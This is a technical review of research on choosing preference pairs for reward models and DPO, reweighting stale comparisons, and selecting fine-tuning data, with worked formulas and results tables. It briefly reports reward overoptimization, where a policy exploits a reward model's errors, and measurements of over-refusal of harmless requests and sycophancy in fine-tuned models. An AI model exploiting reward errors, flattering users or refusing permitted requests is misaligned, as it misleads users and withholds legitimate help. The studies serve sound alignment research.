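Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took their selection rule, which they call active reward modeling, from optimal experimental design. They describe each answer by the numbers that enter the last layer of the reward model. Let z be the difference between these numbers for the two answers in a pair, and p the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first answer. The information that a set of pairs carries about the last layer is the matrix

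M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

and the rule looks for the set with the largest determinant, called a D-optimal design. For example, suppose z has two components and the judge can read two pairs. If both pairs differ only in the first component, the determinant is 0, because the labels carry no information about the second. If each pair differs by 1 in a different component and both comparisons are toss-ups, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If p is 0.9 for both, it falls to 0.0081.

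Checking every possible set would take too long, so Shen and colleagues rank pairs one by one, by how fast the determinant changes as a pair gains weight. This score is proportional to p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is summed over all the candidates. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the rule can miss groups of pairs. If the reward model is wrongly 99% sure about a pair, this factor is about 25 times smaller than for a pair it rates 50–50. The factor zᵀM⁻¹z, which plain uncertainty sampling lacks, can make up for this if the pair is unlike the rest.

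Shen and colleagues used two data sets of harmless and helpful dialogue, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 random prompts with ten answers each, formed 20,000 candidate pairs, and used a selection rule to pick 125 to 1,000 of them. A larger reward model judged the answers. Over five runs, the D-optimal rule and a version that also accounts for earlier labels led to more accurate rankings of answers than the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better.

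The tests used 2,000 held-out prompts from the same data, with 500 answers to each. These answers were not filtered by the selection rule, so the test set includes kinds of answer that the rule undersampled. But the scores are averages, which can hide poor results on a group that the rule missed. Shen and colleagues say they compared eight methods but describe only seven. None of the seven is random sampling, so it is unclear whether they included that baseline.

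### Choosing pairs from the learner's own answers

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so a confident prediction does not lower a pair's score. Its rule picks the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, where z is the difference between the gradients of the language model's implicit reward for the two answers, and V is the sum of z zᵀ over the pairs already chosen. This pair raises the determinant of V the most, so the rule favours pairs unlike those already judged. Lin and colleagues justify the rule with a bound on the error in estimated reward differences. They prove the bound for wide, fully connected networks and argue that the conclusion extends to language models.

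In each round, the current model wrote three new answers to each of 1,000 random prompts, so the judge never labelled an outdated model's answers. The rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for the judge to label, and DPO then trained the model on them. Lin and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. They compared their rule with random sampling and two earlier active methods.

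Lin and colleagues report that their rule gave the highest average reward across models and data sets. One earlier active method did worse than random sampling on Llama 2. They also note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, and in one setting the methods had nearly converged by the last round.

For the evaluation, the trained model answered 100 prompts from the same data, and the reward model that had labelled the training pairs also scored these answers. If the reward model overrated some kind of answer, training would lead to more answers of that kind and the test score would rise.

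The selection rule can also be biased in unintended ways. Lin and colleagues found that the size of the gradient depends on an answer's length, so they rescaled every gradient to length 1 to stop the rule from selecting on answer length. This improved results on long-form questions and made little difference on summaries. Their paper is inconsistent about the original bias, describing it as favouring short answers in one place and long answers in another.

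### Uncertain pairs did worse than random pairs

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, kept every prompt and chose only which two answers to compare. Thirty openly available language models each answered every prompt. A small ensemble of networks estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then retrained the ensemble on all the comparisons so far.

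Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 2 ± 1, B has 3 ± 0.2 and C has 0 ± 0.5. The InfoMax rule selects the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. It picks A and B, because A could turn out better or worse than B. Melikidze and colleagues propose DeltaUCB, which selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. It picks B and C, whose rewards could differ by as much as 3.7.

Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting data set to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The language model's score is an average over four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality). The reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

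| Rule | Pair it picks | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two answers that look best in random draws from the estimates | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | the likely best answer and its closest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
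| MaxMin | the best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | answers from a large and a small model of one family, with the large one assumed better | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | one answer that looks best and one that looks worst in random draws | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model as significant. By that standard, all three established active rules (InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) were worse than random sampling for training the language model. Two of them were good at finding strong answers, but a pair of strong answers has little contrast for DPO to learn from. The two rules that look for large gaps did much better, beating random sampling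 with 60,000 comparisons while using only 5,000 to 10,000. More than half of the advantage of double reversed Thompson sampling over random sampling came from the answer-quality benchmark, although the rule also led on the other three.

The ranking of the rules also depended on which model was trained. InfoMax tied with MaxMinLCB for the worst result for the language model, but did slightly better than random sampling for the reward model. DeltaQwen had the best result for the language model and the worst for the reward model. Van Tulder and Loog's warning that labels chosen for one model may not suit another therefore also applies to preference data.

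The benchmarks differ from the prompts used in selection, so this is the broadest test of the three. The gap-seeking rules also did well with three other prompt collections and two alternatives to DPO. But the answers came from other models, so the experiments do not cover a learner that chooses among its own outputs.

### None of the three corrects for selection

All three groups train on the chosen pairs with the unweighted loss. Most of these rules could not use importance weights, because Shen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and DeltaUCB always take the top-ranked pairs. Thompson sampling draws at random, so each pair has some chance of selection, but Melikidze and colleagues do not compute that chance. Shen and colleagues mention that one could draw pairs with probability proportional to their scores, which would give known probabilities, but they do not combine this with weights.

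| | Active reward modeling | ActiveDPO | ActiveUltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | fixed set, ten per prompt | the learner, fresh each round | 30 other models |
| Judge | a reward model | a reward model | a language model |
| Random sampling as a baseline | unclear | yes | yes |
| Correction for selection | none | none | none |
| Test data | new prompts from the same data | prompts from the same data, same judge | outside benchmarks |

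Reweighting might even be harmful at these budgets. Suppose the 50 pairs in a round of ActiveDPO were the 45 top-ranked pairs and 5 drawn at random from the other 2,955. Each top-ranked pair would get a weight of 1, and each random pair a weight of 2,955/5 = 591. The five random pairs would carry 98.5% of the total weight, so the weighted loss would vary about as much as one based on five labels. The weights would make the sample represent all 3,000 pairs, but the learner would gain almost nothing from the 45 pairs chosen as the most informative.

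### When the reward model's data go out of date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to correct for changes in the language model during training. Sugiyama had earlier used similar weights in regression with actively chosen data.

The reward model learns from answers written by the starting model, but reinforcement learning then changes what the language model writes. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as a person would judge it, levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and the penalty on moving away from the starting model slows it.

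Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to a hypothesis class that is too simple. No reward model in the class matches the judge's preferences everywhere, so training finds the one that fits best on the starting model's answers. A different one would fit best on the current model's answers. More comparisons of the starting model's answers only bring the learner closer to the wrong reward model, as more labels did in the four-group example, so training is inconsistent even with unlimited data.

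Instead of paying for new comparisons of the current model's answers, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. If π₁ is the starting model and πᵢ the current one, a comparison between a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l gets the weight

w = πᵢ(y_w|x) πᵢ(y_l|x) / (π₁(y_w|x) π₁(y_l|x)).

For example, if the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. The probability of the prompt and the probability that the judge prefers y_w cancel from the full ratio because they are the same for both models.

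Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted reward model converges to the best reward model in its class for the current model's answers. Their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, much as Beygelzimer and colleagues' bound is proportional to one over the probability floor.

In principle, the reward model needs retraining with new weights after every update to the language model, but this is too slow. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the language model on 100,000 samples, compute the weights, retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, and then resume training the language model. They also change the penalty so that it keeps the language model close to its state at the last retraining, and they reset the network that predicts expected rewards during reinforcement learning.

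### Weights that are almost equal

Because raw weights vary so much for long answers, Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by combining the two softening methods that Kimura and Hino describe. If P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of a pair of answers under the starting model and the current model, the weight they use is

(P₁ / (0.9 P₀ + 0.1 P₁))^0.001.

The fraction is at most 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, so no comparison's weight can be more than 0.23% above normal. Weights can fall further below 1, but a pair that has become 17,000 times less likely still gets a weight of 0.99. In the chatbot experiments, answers had up to 106 tokens. If training made every token in two answers of that length 40% less likely, the weight would be about 0.90, whereas the raw ratio would be about 10⁻⁴⁷.

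Ackermann and colleagues suggest that using this power is close to taking the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. For 212 tokens, the geometric mean would require a power of 1/212, or about 0.005, so the logarithms of their weights are about one-fifth as large as those the geometric mean would give.

The experiments tested the method with Pythia and Qwen language models on summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. A strong reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled about 278,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of answers that this judge preferred to a reference answer. The last two columns show the new method with its reward model retrained once and twice.

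| Task and model | Starting model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
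| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method improved on standard reinforcement learning in all six settings, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chatbot requests after two retrainings. Only the first row is an average of several runs (three), with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points, so the chatbot gains could be chance. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra retraining added about a fifth to the computing time.

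The weights may contribute little to the gain. Ackermann and colleagues ran a single-seed comparison on summaries with Pythia 1B, in which standard reinforcement learning won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the reward model with weights, reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The remaining gain of 1.1 to 4.2 points is about the size of the variation between runs, and it includes any benefit that retraining would bring without weights. A retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so the language model would lose any advantage it had gained by exploiting the old one's mistakes. Separating this benefit from the effect of the weights would require a run that retrains the reward model with every weight equal to 1, which Ackermann and colleagues do not report.

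Flattening the weights with powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, without the mixture in the denominator, gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard reinforcement learning in the same experiment. Raising the power from 0.001 to 0.03 makes the logarithms of the weights 30 times larger, but it had no consistent effect on the win rate. The weights may hardly matter, or the stronger correction and the extra variance may offset each other. Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights fades in flexible networks is another reason to expect a small effect.

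The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which each "answer" is a point in a square. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. With standard training, the policy improved at first and then got worse as the reward model became inaccurate. With reweighting, the learner came close to the best policy after three stages. These conditions suited reweighting because the reward model was too simple to fit everywhere and the outputs had only two dimensions.

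An incorrect weight can sometimes help too. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with weighted preference optimization, which multiplies the DPO loss by the current model's probabilities without dividing by the starting model's. They note that this weight is correct only if the starting model wrote every answer with equal probability. They say weighted preference optimization consistently improves on DPO, but in their results it beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

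### Choosing example answers during fine-tuning

Selection can also skew the first stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers and no judge compares answers. Developers often score these examples during training and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Zeng, Yang and Yang argue in a July 2026 preprint, *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, that this selection shifts the model's behaviour as well as its skill.

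Selection can be treated as a set of weights on the pool. If example i in a pool of N has weight wᵢ, and aᵢ measures some feature such as its length, selection changes the average of that feature by Σ (wᵢ − 1/N) aᵢ. The average therefore shifts whenever the weights correlate with the feature. Likewise, a loss estimate based on actively chosen points is biased when the weights correlate with the loss.

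Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of about 300,000 examples, with three runs per method. One selection rule favoured examples on which the model had a high loss, another favoured those with high quality scores, and a third favoured varied topics. The table gives results for subsets containing 10% of the pool's tokens. Sycophancy errors are cases where the model agrees with a user's false premise or leading opinion.

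| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Sycophancy errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Varied topics | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Quality with matched features | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

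The high-loss and high-quality rules gave similar task scores, but the resulting models differed by 8 points in how often they refused harmful requests. Differences in the selected data may explain this gap. Long answers were 1.68 times as common among the high-quality examples as in the whole pool, and refusal phrases were 1.47 times as common. Among the high-loss examples, those that agree with the user's premise were 1.31 times as common as in the whole pool.

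The last row uses a rule that Zeng and colleagues designed to limit these shifts. It penalises any subset whose mix of lengths, refusals and other labelled features differs from the pool's. The rule kept almost all of the gain in task score and brought the other measures close to those for random selection. Matching only the mix of topics did little to reduce the shift in length. Unlike an importance weight, the penalty corrects only for features that someone has labelled.

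The evidence for large shifts is weaker than it appears in the table, because Zeng and colleagues do not report how much each behaviour measure varies between runs. They do report an overall drift score, which divides each shift by the standard deviation between runs with random selection and combines the eight results into one distance. The high-loss rule scored 0.42. If every measure counts equally, no single shift can be larger than 0.42 standard deviations. A 4.3-point drop in harmful refusals would then imply a standard deviation of at least 10 points between random runs, so the drop could easily be chance. Alternatively, the published scores may not follow the published formula. Another group would need to repeat the experiment to settle this.

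### Weights, floors and random audits

Of these five papers, only Ackermann and colleagues' paper applies importance weights to judged comparisons. The weights correct for changes in the model that writes the answers, but not for how the answers shown to the judge were selected. None of the five papers tests multiplying the two corrections together, which a developer would need to do when reusing comparisons that an active rule picked from an older model's answers.

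None of the five studies sets a probability floor, so none can show how high the floor would have to be. Shen et al. and Lin et al. draw random prompts in each round, so every prompt has a chance to become a candidate, but the judge still reads only the top-ranked pairs.

These papers use random sampling mainly as an alternative to active selection for choosing training data. Comparing the two can show whether active selection produces a better model on average, but not which mistakes the judge never saw. Lin and colleagues came closest to a random audit in their final test, which scored the trained model's answers to randomly sampled prompts, but this checked the learner and not the judge.

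Researchers could easily check for missed groups in these experiments. The four papers on preference data mainly use models as judges, so researchers could label all 3,000 candidate pairs in a round and compare the learner's error rate on the 50 chosen pairs with its error rate on the rest. They could also leave one kind of answer out of the starting comparisons, as Silcock and Löwe did with hate speech, and see whether the rule ever selects pairs containing it. None of these papers lists either check among its main results. With human judges, comparing error rates would require labeling a random sample of the pairs the rule passed over.
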